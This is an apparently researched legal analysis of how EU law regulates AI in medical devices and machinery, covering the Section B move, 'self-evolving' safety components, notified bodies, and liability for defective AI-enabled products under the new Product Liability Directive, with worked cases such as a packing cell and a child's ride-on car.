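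The proposal would also move both regulations to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I, as Simmons & Simmons' *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation* explains. In *EU AI Act exemptions for medical devices*, Hogan Lovells expects the Commission to bring AI requirements into device law through the MDR's Annex I and common specifications.

Parliament tried to move devices out of Section A sooner, through the Digital Omnibus. It voted for the change by a large majority on 26 March 2026, according to Medical Device Network. The Council wanted to keep both sets of requirements, and MedTech Europe, the industry's European association, reported with regret that the Council prevailed. Devices therefore stayed in Section A. The association now calls the device revision "the critical vehicle" for its unresolved concerns.

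MedTech Europe's *Smarter regulation, not deregulation* makes the industry's case at length, arguing that one set of rules would give manufacturers legal certainty and notified bodies clear criteria, while patients would still have tools that meet robust requirements throughout the tools' life. The case is persuasive on procedure, especially for small companies. Whether patients would be as well protected depends on what the Commission writes into the MDR, and when. Gilbert, a supporter of the move quoted by Medical Device Network, expects a "disorderly transition" before any benefits arrive.

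The industry seldom mentions that device companies could lose a legal right. Article 25 does not apply to Section B products, so unless lawmakers add a similar provision to the MDR, a company that builds on a licensed model would lose its right to a written agreement with its supplier. It would still receive the general information that Article 53 requires from model providers. For the triage tool, the move might not end the AI Act's direct duties, because the tool would remain on the Annex III list. The Act applies only in part to systems that are high-risk because of a Section B product, and it does not specify what happens if they are also high-risk because of their use.

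Those who speak for patients' interests disagree about the main danger. GKV-Spitzenverband warns of far-reaching effects on patient safety, clinical evidence and market surveillance. TMF (2026), a German medical research network, worries more about children and patients with rare diseases, because even safe products for them may disappear if companies cannot afford the evidence and certification. It wants separate routes for such products and wants Rule 11 to take more account of a program's context and use. Changing Rule 11 could matter as much as the move to Section B, because software that dropped to class I would usually no longer need a notified body or, unless Annex III covered it, count as high-risk.

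TÜV-Verband's *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026) opposed taking devices out of the AI Act when health ministers met in September. The association represents testing companies, which earn money from assessments, but its concern about independent checks does not depend on that interest. Apart from the manufacturer, only an outside assessor is sure to have looked at the clinical evidence before the device reaches its first patient.

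Parliament's public health committee voted on the revision on 3 December 2026. It largely kept the Commission's proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. TÜV-Verband responded by warning about exemptions from the AI Act, which suggests that the text still includes the move to Section B or something close to it. Member states have also agreed on a position. Pharma Deutschland complains in *MDR-Reform* that their version keeps the duty to renew certificates, while TÜV-Verband objects in *Medizinprodukte* that it reduces independent checks.

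Parliament aims to vote on its position in early 2027, according to a progress report by the Council of the EU, and Parliament and the Council must then agree on a common text. Unless the revised rules apply before August 2028, makers of diagnostic AI will first have to comply with the AI Act directly and then switch to whatever rules the Commission puts in its place. A company choosing its language model today has to negotiate with the supplier before it knows whether Article 25 will ever apply to the contract.

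## Machinery with AI safety functions

Machinery moved to Section B of Annex I in July 2026, a change the medical device industry wants for its own products. A company that builds a robot on someone else's model will therefore get its AI duties from machinery law, once the Commission has written them. On 20 January 2027, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, replaces a directive from 2006.

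### How machine builders assess risk

Suppose a company builds packing cells for warehouses. In each cell, a robot arm moves goods from a conveyor into boxes. A licensed general-purpose model uses camera images to determine how the arm should grip each item. Workers step into the cell to clear jams.

The company would start with ISO 12100, the basic standard on machine risk. The company first defines the limits of the machine: who will use it, for what, in how much space and for how many years. It then lists the hazards in every phase of use, including cleaning and repair, and estimates each risk from the severity and likelihood of the harm. If a risk is too high, the company first tries to reduce it by changing the design, perhaps with a lighter or slower arm. Guards and protective devices come next, and warnings last, as they do for medical devices. The company then repeats the analysis,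 because a new guard can create a new hazard.

ISO 12100 is a "type A" standard, which applies to all machines. Type B standards deal with one aspect of safety, or one kind of safeguard, across many machines. For example, ISO 13849-1 grades safety-related control systems from a to e by how rarely they fail dangerously. Type C standards cover particular machines, such as ISO 10218 for industrial robots, and take precedence over type A and B standards where they differ. Mahler (2024), in *Smart Robotics in the EU Legal Framework*, puts the number of technical standards connected with the old directive at over a thousand.

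According to the Commission's guide to the old Machinery Directive, following a type A standard alone does not give a full presumption of conformity, because a general method cannot show that a particular machine is safe. A type C standard gives the presumption for every requirement it covers. JTC 21's AI standards resemble types A and B, and there is no type C standard for an AI system that detects people near a robot arm. *Control systems in the new regulation*, from Techniques de l'Ingénieur, includes in its reading list a 2021 ISO technical report on machine learning and ISO 12100, but that report only gives guidance.

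### Which machines need an outside assessor

Most machine builders assess their own products. The 2006 directive lists more dangerous machines, such as circular saws and presses, but even their makers can certify their own machines if they follow cited standards that cover all the relevant requirements. Otherwise they need a notified body.

The Machinery Regulation divides the list into Parts A and B. Makers of machines in Part B can still avoid using a notified body if they follow harmonised standards. For Part A, a notified body must take part whichever standards the manufacturer has followed. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* lists six categories in Part A. Four are mechanical, including vehicle servicing lifts. The fifth covers components that ensure a safety function and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches", and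 the sixth covers machines with such systems built in. For machines in the sixth category, the notified body has to assess only the AI system.

The list applies to AI only if it *ensures* a safety function. A model that decides how to grip a box does not ensure one, even if a bad grip puts more demand on the safety system. Intertek, which sells testing services, describes the change more broadly in *When Machines Learn* (2025). It warns that machines whose AI "can influence safety functions" will in many cases lose self-declared CE marking.

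The European Union can list a category in Part A only if it presents a serious risk and meets at least one of four further conditions. Two of these, a lack of harmonised standards and uncertainty about how to assess the risks of a new technology, fit AI well, but both could be temporary. If good standards become available, the Commission could move the AI categories to Part B, and manufacturers could then use those standards to avoid assessment by a notified body.

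Under Recital 54 of the Machinery Regulation, a machine does not need outside certification merely because it contains a separately sold safety component that a third party has already assessed. The packing cell company could therefore also reduce its work by buying a certified AI person detector and leaving that assessment to the detector's maker. It cannot do this with a bare language or vision model, because a safety component must be "designed or intended to fulfil a safety function", and companies do not normally sell general-purpose models for that. If the cell company turns the model into a person detector, the company itself has to get the detector assessed.

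### Whether a frozen model is "self-evolving"

A licensed model has usually stopped learning by the time customers receive it. The Machinery Regulation does not define "self-evolving behaviour", so it is unclear whether the list covers a model that stops a robot arm but no longer learns.

Intertek (2025) argues that it does, because the model's behaviour evolved during training, even though its parameters are now fixed. Intertek expressly includes systems that use transfer learning from foundation models, another name for large general-purpose models. Recital 54 gives this reading some support, since it justifies outside assessment by citing "data dependency, opacity, autonomy and connectivity", and a frozen model can have all four. A narrow reading would also leave the AI categories nearly empty, since few manufacturers would let a safety function keep learning in a factory.

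The wording favours the narrow reading. Every machine learning model gets its behaviour from training, so if training alone made a model "self-evolving", the term would add nothing to "using machine learning approaches". The Commission's 2021 proposal listed AI systems ensuring safety functions without the "self-evolving" qualification, which the legislature added. Recital 32 refers to an "intended evolution" of behaviour during the product's life. Intertek would gain business from the broader reading.

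Recital 55 doesn't settle whether a frozen model is excluded. It excludes software that is "incapable of learning or evolving" and programmed only to carry out certain automated functions. A frozen model is arguably incapable of learning or evolving, but nobody programmed its responses.

The narrow reading seems stronger for a model stored inside the machine than for one that runs on its provider's servers, because the latter's behaviour can change during the machine's life, even though the provider makes the change. In either case, a cautious builder would plan for an assessment by a notified body. If it skips the assessment and an authority later takes Intertek's view, it will have sold every machine unlawfully.

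The answer also determines whether any AI-specific rules apply. Robot arms are not otherwise on the list, so if using a frozen model does not put them there, the packing cell needs no third-party assessment, its AI is not high-risk under Article 6(1) of the AI Act, and the AI requirements that the Commission is to write will not cover it.

Circular saws are different because they are in Part B. In its draft guidelines, the European Commission treats machines in both parts as requiring third-party assessment, whichever procedure the manufacturer chooses. An AI system that stops the blade when a hand comes near would therefore be high-risk even if its model never changes, although the same model might not be high-risk in a robot arm.

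Official guidance on AI safety functions is late, as the Machinery Regulation applies in less than seven weeks. According to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, the editors of the Commission's new guide had not fully agreed on the text about these functions in October 2026. In November, the Commission's expert group approved four other chapters, on subjects such as seat belts and vibration. The Commission's guide will not be binding.

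### What the move to Section B changed

The July 2026 amendment left boilers in Section A, so a boiler and a packing cell with high-risk AI now come under different rules.

| | Boiler | Packing cell |
|---|---|---|
| Source of AI requirements | AI Act, directly | Annex III of the Machinery Regulation, once the Commission has amended it |
| Date | 2 August 2028 | 2 August 2028 at the latest |
| Presumption of conformity | Article 40 of the AI Act | Article 20(10) of the Machinery Regulation |
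| Notified body's qualification | Must apply for designation under the AI Act | Designation under the Machinery Regulation |
| Written agreement with the model company | Article 25(4) of the AI Act | No equivalent |
| General information about the model | Article 53 of the AI Act | Article 53 of the AI Act |

The AI Act's new list of designation codes for notified bodies includes one for generative AI but none for machinery. A notified body that assesses the packing cell's model must be competent under machinery law, but it doesn't need the AI Act's designation for generative AI.

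The packing cell may also lack the boiler's grace period. Under the AI Act, a boiler type already on sale in August 2028 can stay on sale unchanged, but that rule, as worded, covers only the Act's duties. Unless the Commission includes a transition period in the machinery rules, cells sold after the new requirements take effect must meet them, even if their design is years old.

Article 20(10), which the European Union added in 2026, creates a temporary presumption of conformity. A high-risk system that follows the relevant AI Act standards is presumed to meet the machinery requirements on high-risk AI until the Commission cites AI standards for machinery or adopts common specifications. The presumption is of little use for now because the Commission has cited only EN 18286, on quality management, and has not yet written the machinery requirements.

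Once it has, EN 18286 may help the robot builder more than the boiler company. Article 40 of the AI Act probably does not extend the presumption of conformity to Article 17, which covers quality management. But the Commission must reflect Article 17 in Annex III of the Machinery Regulation, and Article 20(10) gives a presumption of conformity with the AI requirements in that annex. The robot builder would then have a presumption of conformity for quality management that the boiler company probably lacks.

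The drafting leaves two other questions open. Article 40 gives a presumption only "to the extent that" a standard covers a requirement, but Article 20(10) does not include that limit. Read literally, it might let a company that followed only EN 18286 claim the presumption for accuracy too. Recital 42 refers to standards "that cover the relevant essential requirements", so the sensible reading is that the limit still applies. It is also unclear whether the first machinery standard, for example on event logs, would end the borrowed presumption for all the other requirements. It would make more sense for the presumption to end one requirement at a time.

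To certify its own product, a saw maker must follow standards that cover all the relevant requirements, which will include the AI requirements by August 2028. Article 20(10) does not specify whether borrowed standards count. If they do, a general AI standard could help a manufacturer avoid outside assessment, even though machinery practice does not accept a general standard alone as full proof of safety.

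### The missing right to an agreement

The amending regulation requires the Commission to carry over into machinery law the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems (Chapter III, Section 2) and its Articles 17, 19, 72 and 73, on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and serious incidents. Article 25, which gives the boiler company its right to a written agreement, is not on the list, and Article 2(2) of the AI Act does not apply it directly to Section B products. From August 2028, the packing cell company could therefore have much the same duties as the boiler company without that right.

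The Commission probably cannot impose a duty on a model company that makes no machinery. It can add health and safety requirements to Annex III, but the European Union defines these as rules on the design and construction of products, and such a duty is not one. Quality management is not one either, but the legislature expressly told the Commission to include it. The Commission could require machine builders to obtain information from their suppliers, but this would add to the builders' duties without obliging suppliers to provide it.

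A robot arm sold without a tool or a specific task is usually "partly completed machinery", and machinery law requires its maker to provide assembly instructions. A company that builds the arm into a robot cell therefore has a legal right to those instructions, but machinery law gives it no similar right to instructions for the AI model that determines where the arm moves.

Article 53 still helps the cell company, because its duties fall on the provider of the model, while Article 2(2) limits only the rules for high-risk systems. Unless the open-source exception applies, the company is still entitled to the Annex XII information and to a good understanding of the model. The provider must keep this information up to date, so a new version of the model should come with new documents. But Article 53 does not require the provider to give advance notice of a change, report error rates on warehouse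 images or allow access for testing.

How much the robot builder has lost is debatable, since even a boiler company can do little to make an unwilling supplier agree. But a supplier risks a fine only for refusing the boiler company. Robot builders may still benefit indirectly, because a model company has little reason to withhold from them a supplement it has already written for high-risk customers.

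### The dispute over the move

The main argument for the move is that it avoids duplicated work. When the Machinery Regulation came out, CEMA, which represents farm machinery makers, noted that self-evolving systems would need a notified body and that the coming AI law would "impose additional requirements" on them. The European Union cited possible overlaps between the two laws and the specific nature of the machinery sector in support of the move. About 98% of machinery companies are small or medium-sized, and many would struggle with two sets of rules. Machinery committees, unlike a general AI committee, also know how fast a robot arm moves and how much distance it needs to stop.

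Ståhl and Romani (2026), both officials of the European Trade Union Confederation, argue against the move in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*. They describe a forklift whose AI emergency brake fails to recognise a worker who steps out from behind a stack of boxes. Nobody can tell afterwards whether the sensors or the training data were at fault, because there is no record. They object to a "two-year limbo" before machinery gets its AI rules, and argue that standards cannot create protections that the law does not guarantee.

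The delay until August 2028 applies to boilers as well as machinery. But a boiler company can already read its future duties, and most of them will apply even if the Commission does nothing. If the Commission is late with the machinery rules, however, the AI Act's requirements do not apply in their place. Parliament and the Council can take up to four months to object, so the Commission should adopt the rules by about the start of April 2028 to be safe. Ståhl and Romani are also right about standards, because a presumption of conformity offers no protection if the requirements do not exist.

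Annex III of the Machinery Regulation already provides some protection. It requires self-evolving control systems to keep the machine within its defined task and movement space and to record data about safety-related decisions. The company must keep this data for a year but has to show it only to authorities, so the forklift driver and the safety representative might still not learn what went wrong.

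Ståhl and Romani fear that a narrower definition of "safety component" could remove AI-supported braking from the high-risk category. This is unlikely under the present definition, because an emergency brake is meant to prevent injury. The word "self-evolving" is more likely to exclude their example. Ordinary forklifts are on the machinery list only if they have self-evolving safety functions, so a forklift with a frozen model might avoid both assessment by a notified body and the new AI requirements.

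Mahler points out that machinery law concentrates on health and safety, while the AI Act also protects human rights. A failure can concern both. For example, a detector that often misses people in wheelchairs is dangerous and discriminatory. The Commission could more easily leave out bias that injures nobody when it turns the AI Act's requirements into "health and safety requirements" for machines.

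### Two designs for one packing cell

The packing cell company can avoid most of these problems by designing the cell differently. In one design, the model only plans how the arm grips each item. A laser scanner and a conventional safety controller stop the arm when anyone enters, whatever the model outputs. The model has no safety function, and its failure endangers nobody if the scanner and fence contain every mistake, including a thrown box. The company can do its own assessment of the cell and may need little from the model company beyond the Article 53 information.

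The scanner also stops the arm when someone walks past, which slows down packing. In a second version, the company removes the scanner and uses the model's camera images to distinguish a worker reaching into the cell from one passing by. The European Commission gives a similar system as an example of a safety component. If a frozen model counts as self-evolving, a notified body has to examine it.

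The company must then show that the model detects people reliably. Suppose its risk assessment calls for level d under ISO 13849-1, which allows less than one dangerous failure per million hours. If workers enter the cell ten times an hour and the company holds the model to the same limit, the model must miss fewer than one entry in ten million. The company would need about 30 million entries without a miss to show this with 95% confidence by testing alone, and one cell would take about 340 years to record them.

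The limit in ISO 13849-1 concerns hardware faults, and the standard covers software through rules on how engineers develop it. Neither approach suits a model that can fail to detect a person even when every part is working. A notified body could still reasonably ask why the camera should be allowed to fail more often than the scanner it replaces.

The company could collect evidence faster by running the camera alongside the scanner in customers' existing cells, with the scanner still in control. A thousand cells would record 30 million entries in about four months. If the model provider then released a new version, the company might have to start again. Under Recital 32 of the Machinery Regulation, the original risk assessment should address foreseen software updates, so the company could not treat the new version as a surprise. But without a contractual right to notice, it might not learn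 about the update until the model had already changed.

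## Who pays when a compliant product causes harm

If a child's ride-on car meets every cited standard and still hits a wall, the presumption of conformity makes it harder for an authority to take the car off the market, but it does not oblige a court to reject the child's claim for compensation.

### A cracked youth centre in Dublin

The main authority on this question is *James Elliott Construction Limited v Irish Asphalt Limited*, a 2016 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice. James Elliott Construction built a youth centre in Ballymun, Dublin, and laid its floors on compacted crushed rock bought from Irish Asphalt. After the work ended, cracks in the floors and ceilings made the building unusable. The builder accepted responsibility, spent €1.5 million on repairs and sued Irish Asphalt in 2008.

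The Irish High Court blamed pyrite, a mineral that made the rock expand when damp. Rock removed from the building failed tests against the Irish version of a harmonised standard, particularly on sulphur. Irish sales law implies a term that goods are of merchantable quality, roughly meaning fit for their usual purposes. In December 2014 the Supreme Court held that Irish Asphalt had broken that term, but not a separate one on fitness for the buyer's particular purpose, according to Keating Chambers' *James Elliott Construction Ltd v Irish Asphalt* (2014).

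The Supreme Court also asked the Court of Justice whether a court must presume that a product made to a harmonised standard is merchantable. The Court of Justice answered no, because the presumption exists only to let products circulate freely in the EU and does not harmonise national sales law. It also held that the Irish courts could use tests that the standard did not prescribe and that were carried out long after delivery.

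The rock had failed the standard, so the case is not an example of a supplier being held liable for a compliant product. It also concerned a contract and an older law on construction products. But the reasoning applies well to AI products, because Article 40 of the AI Act likewise creates a presumption of conformity with the Act's own requirements and does not mention compensation.

### The new Product Liability Directive

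A child who gets the car as a birthday present has no contract with anyone. Since 1985, EU law has therefore made manufacturers pay for injuries caused by defective products, even if they were not at fault. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the new Product Liability Directive, replaces the 1985 law for products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. The original text had "after 9 December", while the old law covers products sold before that date, so neither law would have covered a product first sold on 9 December. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) closed this gap in May.

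The start date of the new liability rules applies to each unit rather than to the product type. A new boiler is therefore covered by those rules even if its design is exempt from the AI Act's high-risk rules because the type was already on sale in August 2028.

Member states have until 9 December to write the directive into national law, and many will be late. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey from late summer, found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve states had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known progress. Germany has made progress since then. The Bundestag scheduled its vote for 8 October (Hausding, *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, 2026) and passed the bill that week (press release, *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*,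 2026). The German rules will cover apps and AI systems from 9 December (Nicolas, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, 2026). Austria's government had not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December (Januschewsky, *Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026).

A person cannot normally rely on a directive against a private company. If a state misses the deadline for putting the directive into national law, an injured person has to ask the court to interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as possible, or seek damages from the state.

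The main change for AI is that software now expressly counts as a product. Under the recitals of the European Union's *Liability for defective products* (2024), the adopted text, this applies whether the software sits on a device or runs in the cloud. Only natural persons can claim, and only for death or injury, including medically recognised psychological harm; damage to property, unless its owner used it exclusively for work; and the loss of private data. James Elliott Construction could not have used the directive to recover the cost of its repairs.

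### What the injured child has to prove

Suppose that in late 2028 the toy company sells its ride-on car, whose automatic brake uses a model bought from a supplier. By then the Commission has cited standards for all the AI requirements. The company has followed these and the toy standards, and has carried out its own assessment of the car. Its test plan allows the car to miss one obstacle in 100,000, and the car meets that limit. On an overcast afternoon in 2029, the car drives a five-year-old into a grey wall. The child suffers a lasting head injury, and the damage comes to €400,000.

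Under Article 10(1), the child's lawyers must prove the damage, a defect, and the causal link between them. Under Article 7(1), a product is defective if it is less safe than people may reasonably expect, or less safe than the law requires. The toy company can answer the second test by showing that the car met the AI Act and toy law, but the car could still be defective under the first.

Article 7(2) requires the court to consider all the circumstances. Several of those it lists favour the child, including the needs of the intended users and the failure of a product whose purpose is to prevent damage. The company can argue that no brake works every time. It can also offer its compliance as evidence, because the list includes "relevant product safety requirements".

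The weight of that evidence depends on who set the limit. A limit set by a toy safety committee for this kind of car would be decent evidence of what the public may expect, but one the company chose for itself, as the draft of EN 18286 permits, is mainly evidence of what the company found acceptable. If 50,000 of these cars each approach 20 obstacles a day, a miss rate of one in 100,000 means ten missed obstacles daily. A court would probably find the car defective if the wall was ordinary and the light was normal.

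### Getting the evidence

Under Article 9, once the child's lawyers have made the claim plausible, the court must order the toy company to disclose relevant evidence at its disposal, as far as this is necessary and proportionate. That could include the test plan, the results and the records of earlier collisions, which customers do not otherwise get. According to the recitals, it can also include new documents that the company compiles from what it has. The court can protect trade secrets, for example by restricting who may attend hearings.

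However, the toy company can disclose only the evidence it holds, and the model company has the results of its own evaluations. Article 9 covers evidence held by the defendant, while the recitals leave disclosure by third parties to national law. If the toy company never obtained the error rates, the child's lawyers may have to sue the model company as well to see them.

They may not need them. Article 10 contains several presumptions that help claimants, all of which the defendant can rebut.

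| What the court finds | What follows |
|---|---|
| The defendant failed to disclose evidence under Article 9 | The court presumes a defect, Article 10(2)(a) |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule intended to prevent this kind of damage | The court presumes a defect, Article 10(2)(b) |
| An obvious malfunction in foreseeable use caused the damage | The court presumes a defect, Article 10(2)(c) |
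| The product is defective, and the damage is typical of that defect | The court presumes the causal link, Article 10(3) |
| Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, and a defect or causal link is likely | The court presumes the defect, the causal link or both, Article 10(4) |
| The product followed a cited standard | No presumption; the court weighs it as evidence |

A car's failure to brake for a wall looks like an obvious malfunction. There is also good reason to treat the toy's miss as a malfunction, although the company could object that statistical systems normally miss occasionally. The recitals give an exploding glass bottle as their example of a malfunction, and manufacturers know that a tiny proportion of bottles fail too.

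If the court accepted it anyway, the child could turn to Article 10(4). The recitals mention machine learning as a possible source of excessive difficulty, and a claimant does not have to explain the AI system's specific characteristics. The child's lawyers would still have to show that a defect was likely, perhaps by running the same car at the same wall. That test might prove little if the model company had replaced the model since the accident.

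### Breach helps the claimant more than compliance helps the defendant

Article 10(2)(b) makes safety law more useful to claimants than to manufacturers. If the car had broken a relevant safety rule, the toy company would have had to prove that the car was not defective, but compliance has no equivalent effect in the company's favour.

Under the recitals, the presumption that a product is defective also applies if the product lacks the means to log information about its operation that the law requires. A toy company that left out event logs to save money could therefore lose its best evidence and have its product presumed defective. Breaches of purely organisational rules are less certain to trigger the presumption, because the rule must be intended to protect against the risk that led to the damage. It would be hard to argue that a missing signature in the quality manual breaches such a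 rule.

Harmonised standards are voluntary, so departing from one does not trigger the presumption. The child's lawyers would have to show that the car failed the legal requirement behind the standard. This could be difficult for accuracy, because the AI Act requires only an "appropriate" level. Both the lawyers and the company could use a standard as a benchmark.

The toy company would gain little by arguing that the presumption of conformity protects it against Article 10(2)(b). The child's lawyers have to prove the breach with or without a presumption, and they can win without any breach if the car was less safe than the public is entitled to expect. The argument does have some basis, because Article 10(2)(b) depends on whether the car met EU safety law, and Article 40 of the AI Act does not limit its presumption to disputes with authorities. *James Elliott* does not fully rebut the argument,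 because it concerned national sales law, whereas the liability directive uses EU safety requirements as part of its own test.

### The toy company's defences

Article 11 lists the defences, which the defendant has to prove. A company that followed harmonised standards will rarely be able to use the one in Article 11(1)(d), which covers defects "due to compliance of the product with legal requirements". That defence applies only if the law forced the company to build in the defect. Harmonised standards are voluntary, so the company could have used a better method.

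A manufacturer can also escape liability if the defect probably arose after the product went on sale. Article 11(2) removes this defence if the defect comes from software within the manufacturer's control, including an update, or from the lack of an update needed for safety. Software is still within the manufacturer's control when a supplier changes it with the manufacturer's consent. If the toy company connected its cars to a model under terms that let the model company update the model, the toy company has probably consented, even if it never heard about the update that caused the accident. It would then be liable to the child for a change it could not prevent or test.

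Claims normally expire ten years after the product goes on sale, but a substantial modification starts a new period. The new directive's recitals expressly include modifications made through software. A boiler from 2025 could arguably come under the directive if a replacement AI model substantially changes it in 2027.

The development risk defence in Article 11(1)(e) covers defects that nobody could have discovered with the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge accessible, regardless of what the toy company itself knew. The company could argue that the model company's unpublished results were not accessible. But people in the field know that vision models miss objects, and ordinary testing with grey walls might have revealed this weakness. Member states can also exclude the defence. Finland's draft does, while Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden keep it, according to *EU Member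 States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025), an overview from the law firm Covington with updates to August 2026.

Even if the parents should have watched more closely, that would not reduce the child's compensation. Article 13 allows a reduction for the fault of the injured person, or of someone for whom the injured person is responsible, and a five-year-old is not responsible for a parent.

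### Whether the model company must pay too

Under Article 8(1)(b), the manufacturer of a defective component is also liable if the component made the finished product defective. The child can therefore sue the model company if a model counts as a component.

The European Union's recitals name AI systems as an example of software and treat "AI system providers" as manufacturers, but they do not mention general-purpose models. Because the AI Act distinguishes models from systems, a model company could argue that lawmakers left models out deliberately. It could also argue that a model is a file of numbers, and that the recitals exclude information, "the content of digital files" and "the mere source code of software".

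A model built into a product is better seen as a component. Article 4(4) covers "any item, whether tangible or intangible" that a manufacturer integrates into a product, and a component does not have to be a complete system. The recitals base liability for software on the damage it can cause "through its execution". Unlike an e-book, which people read, a model's weights are run by the car, and the result determines whether it brakes.

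A model that the product reaches over the internet is even easier to classify as a component, because the definition includes a "related service", a digital service without which the product could not perform one of its functions. One example in the recitals is a voice assistant that controls products, which closely resembles the talking control panel on the boiler. No court has ruled on either kind of model, since the directive does not apply yet.

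Developers of open-source models may escape liability, because the directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If the toy company used such a model, the company, not the developer, would be liable for the model's defects. The exclusion is less likely to protect a company that gives away a model to attract customers to its cloud service, because a supply can be commercial even when it is free of charge.

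The child's lawyers would next have to show that the model itself was defective. This is harder to show for the model than for the car, because it is unclear how much safety the public may expect of a model that can caption photographs, read invoices and detect walls. If the model company advertised it for detecting obstacles, the public may expect a good deal of safety. If the documentation warned that the model was unreliable in poor light, the company can argue that the model was used beyond its stated limits and was not defective. A warning does not make a defective product safe, but it does help to show what the product was meant to be used for.

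Article 11(1)(f) also exempts the model company from liability if it proves that the car's defect is attributable to the car's design or to instructions the toy company gave it.

In one version, the model had always been poor at recognising grey walls. The model company had told the toy company, which relied on the camera anyway and didn't put a cheap contact sensor in the bumper. The model company would have a strong defence, because relying on the camera was the toy company's design decision.

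In the other case, the model recognised grey walls reliably until the model company updated it in spring 2029. The toy company's records show that the model passed before the update. The model company could still argue that a well-designed car would have had the bumper sensor. But it would have to prove that the defect was due to the missing sensor rather than its update, which would be difficult if the car had worked safely before.

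The defence gives model companies a reason to tell integrators about weaknesses, because they can blame a design that ignored a disclosed weakness but can hardly expect a toy company to have designed around a secret one. This incentive applies as soon as the directive does, long before Article 25 of the AI Act requires anyone to disclose failure modes for toys. The incentive is limited, though, because a general warning against using the model for safety purposes is easier to write than a table of error rates and may protect the model company nearly as well.

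If the model company is outside the EU, Article 8(1)(c) of the liability directive lets the child sue the importer or the authorised representative of the component's manufacturer. Article 54 of the AI Act generally requires a non-EU model provider to appoint a representative in the EU. The liability directive's definition of a representative seems wide enough to include this appointee, which may have expected to handle only paperwork.

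### Recourse and contract caps

If both companies are liable, the child can claim the full €400,000 from either of them. Article 15 prevents them from using a contract to limit what they owe the child. Their contract and, under Article 14, national law then determine how they share the cost.

Suppose a court would assign 60% of the responsibility to the model company because of its update. Without a contract, the toy company would pay the child €400,000 and recover €240,000 from the model company. But if their agreement capped the model company's liability at the past year's fees of €20,000, the toy company would recover only that amount and bear the other €380,000.

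| Contract between the companies | Toy company bears | Model company bears |
|---|---|---|
| No relevant clause | €160,000 | €240,000 |
| Model company's liability capped at €20,000 | €380,000 | €20,000 |
| Toy company must reimburse the model company for all customers' claims | €400,000 | €0 |
| Same reimbursement clause, but the toy company is insolvent and uninsured | €0 | €400,000 |

The last row is why even a powerful model company cannot contract out of the risk completely. If it is the only solvent defendant, it could have to pay the entire claim, even if it has never heard of the toy company. A careful model company would therefore want its customers to have insurance.

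A liability cap also applies only if it is part of the contract. In the Irish case, the supplier tried to limit its liability to the cost of replacing the rock, but the Supreme Court refused because the terms on the supplier's delivery dockets had never become part of the agreement, according to A&L Goodbody's *Pyrite case referred to CJEU*. A toy company that clicked to accept a model company's online terms will find it harder to argue that they aren't part of the contract. It might instead challenge the cap as unfair in places like Germany, where courts can strike down unreasonable standard terms even between businesses.

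The directive's one specific rule on waivers, Article 12(2), bars a manufacturer from seeking recourse against a micro or small enterprise that supplied defective software if the manufacturer waived that right by contract. A 30-person firm that adapts vision models for toy makers could benefit from this rule, but a large model company could not. The directive probably does not affect the validity of waivers in favour of large suppliers, because Article 15 protects only the injured person and Article 14 leaves recourse to national law. Freeman and colleagues report that the German and Slovak drafts omit Article 12(2), and that the German government considers it unnecessary because contract law already allows such agreements.

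Even without a cap, the toy company has to prove that the model was at fault. James Elliott Construction, which had paid for the repairs, similarly had to show that a bought-in material had caused the damage. It could do so because the rock was still in the building and could be tested. The model version that missed the wall may no longer be on the model company's servers when the case begins. Besides negotiating over the cap, an integrator should therefore ask its supplier to preserve old versions, or at least keep its own record of inputs and outputs.

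### When the certifier misses the fault

An injured person may also want to sue the notified body that approved the product, particularly if the manufacturer is bankrupt. The Product Liability Directive provides no basis for this claim, because Article 8 does not list notified bodies among the liable businesses. Any claim therefore depends on national law, which usually requires proof of negligence.

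The leading case concerns Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company that filled breast implants with industrial silicone. Elisabeth Schmitt received PIP implants in Germany in 2008 and had them removed in 2012, after the fraud came to light. PIP was insolvent, so Schmitt claimed €40,000 from TÜV Rheinland, the notified body that had assessed PIP's quality system. She argued that a check of delivery notes and invoices would have exposed the fraud.

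In *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (C-219/15), the Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records. But they had to take all necessary steps once there was evidence that a device might not comply. The Court accepted that notified bodies exist to protect patients, but left national law to determine when they must pay for a failure.

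National courts reached different conclusions. Germany's Federal Court of Justice dismissed Schmitt's claim later in 2017 because TÜV Rheinland had had no reason for suspicion. In 2020, in a health insurer's case, the same court held that notified bodies can in principle be liable to patients, and sent the case back to the lower court. The Paris Court of Appeal found in 2021 that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent.

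Device law now requires unannounced audits, so a notified body that never carried one out would be easier to sue. A notified body assessing a triage tool built on generative AI can demand the device company's documents, but like that company, it may never see the model company's results. Under *Schmitt*, its liability would depend largely on whether it had reason to be suspicious. An unexplained change in the tool's answers between two audits should count as a reason, even if the version name had stayed the same.

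The ride-on car was self-assessed, so there is no notified body to sue. If both the toy company and the model company were insolvent, the child would depend on insurance or a state compensation scheme, which Article 8(5) allows but does not require.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In September 2022 the Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims that product liability does not cover. It would have kept national rules on fault but made fault-based claims easier to prove. Courts could have ordered providers and users of high-risk AI systems to disclose evidence, even if they were not defendants. In some cases, courts would also have presumed that a defendant's fault had caused the AI system's output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

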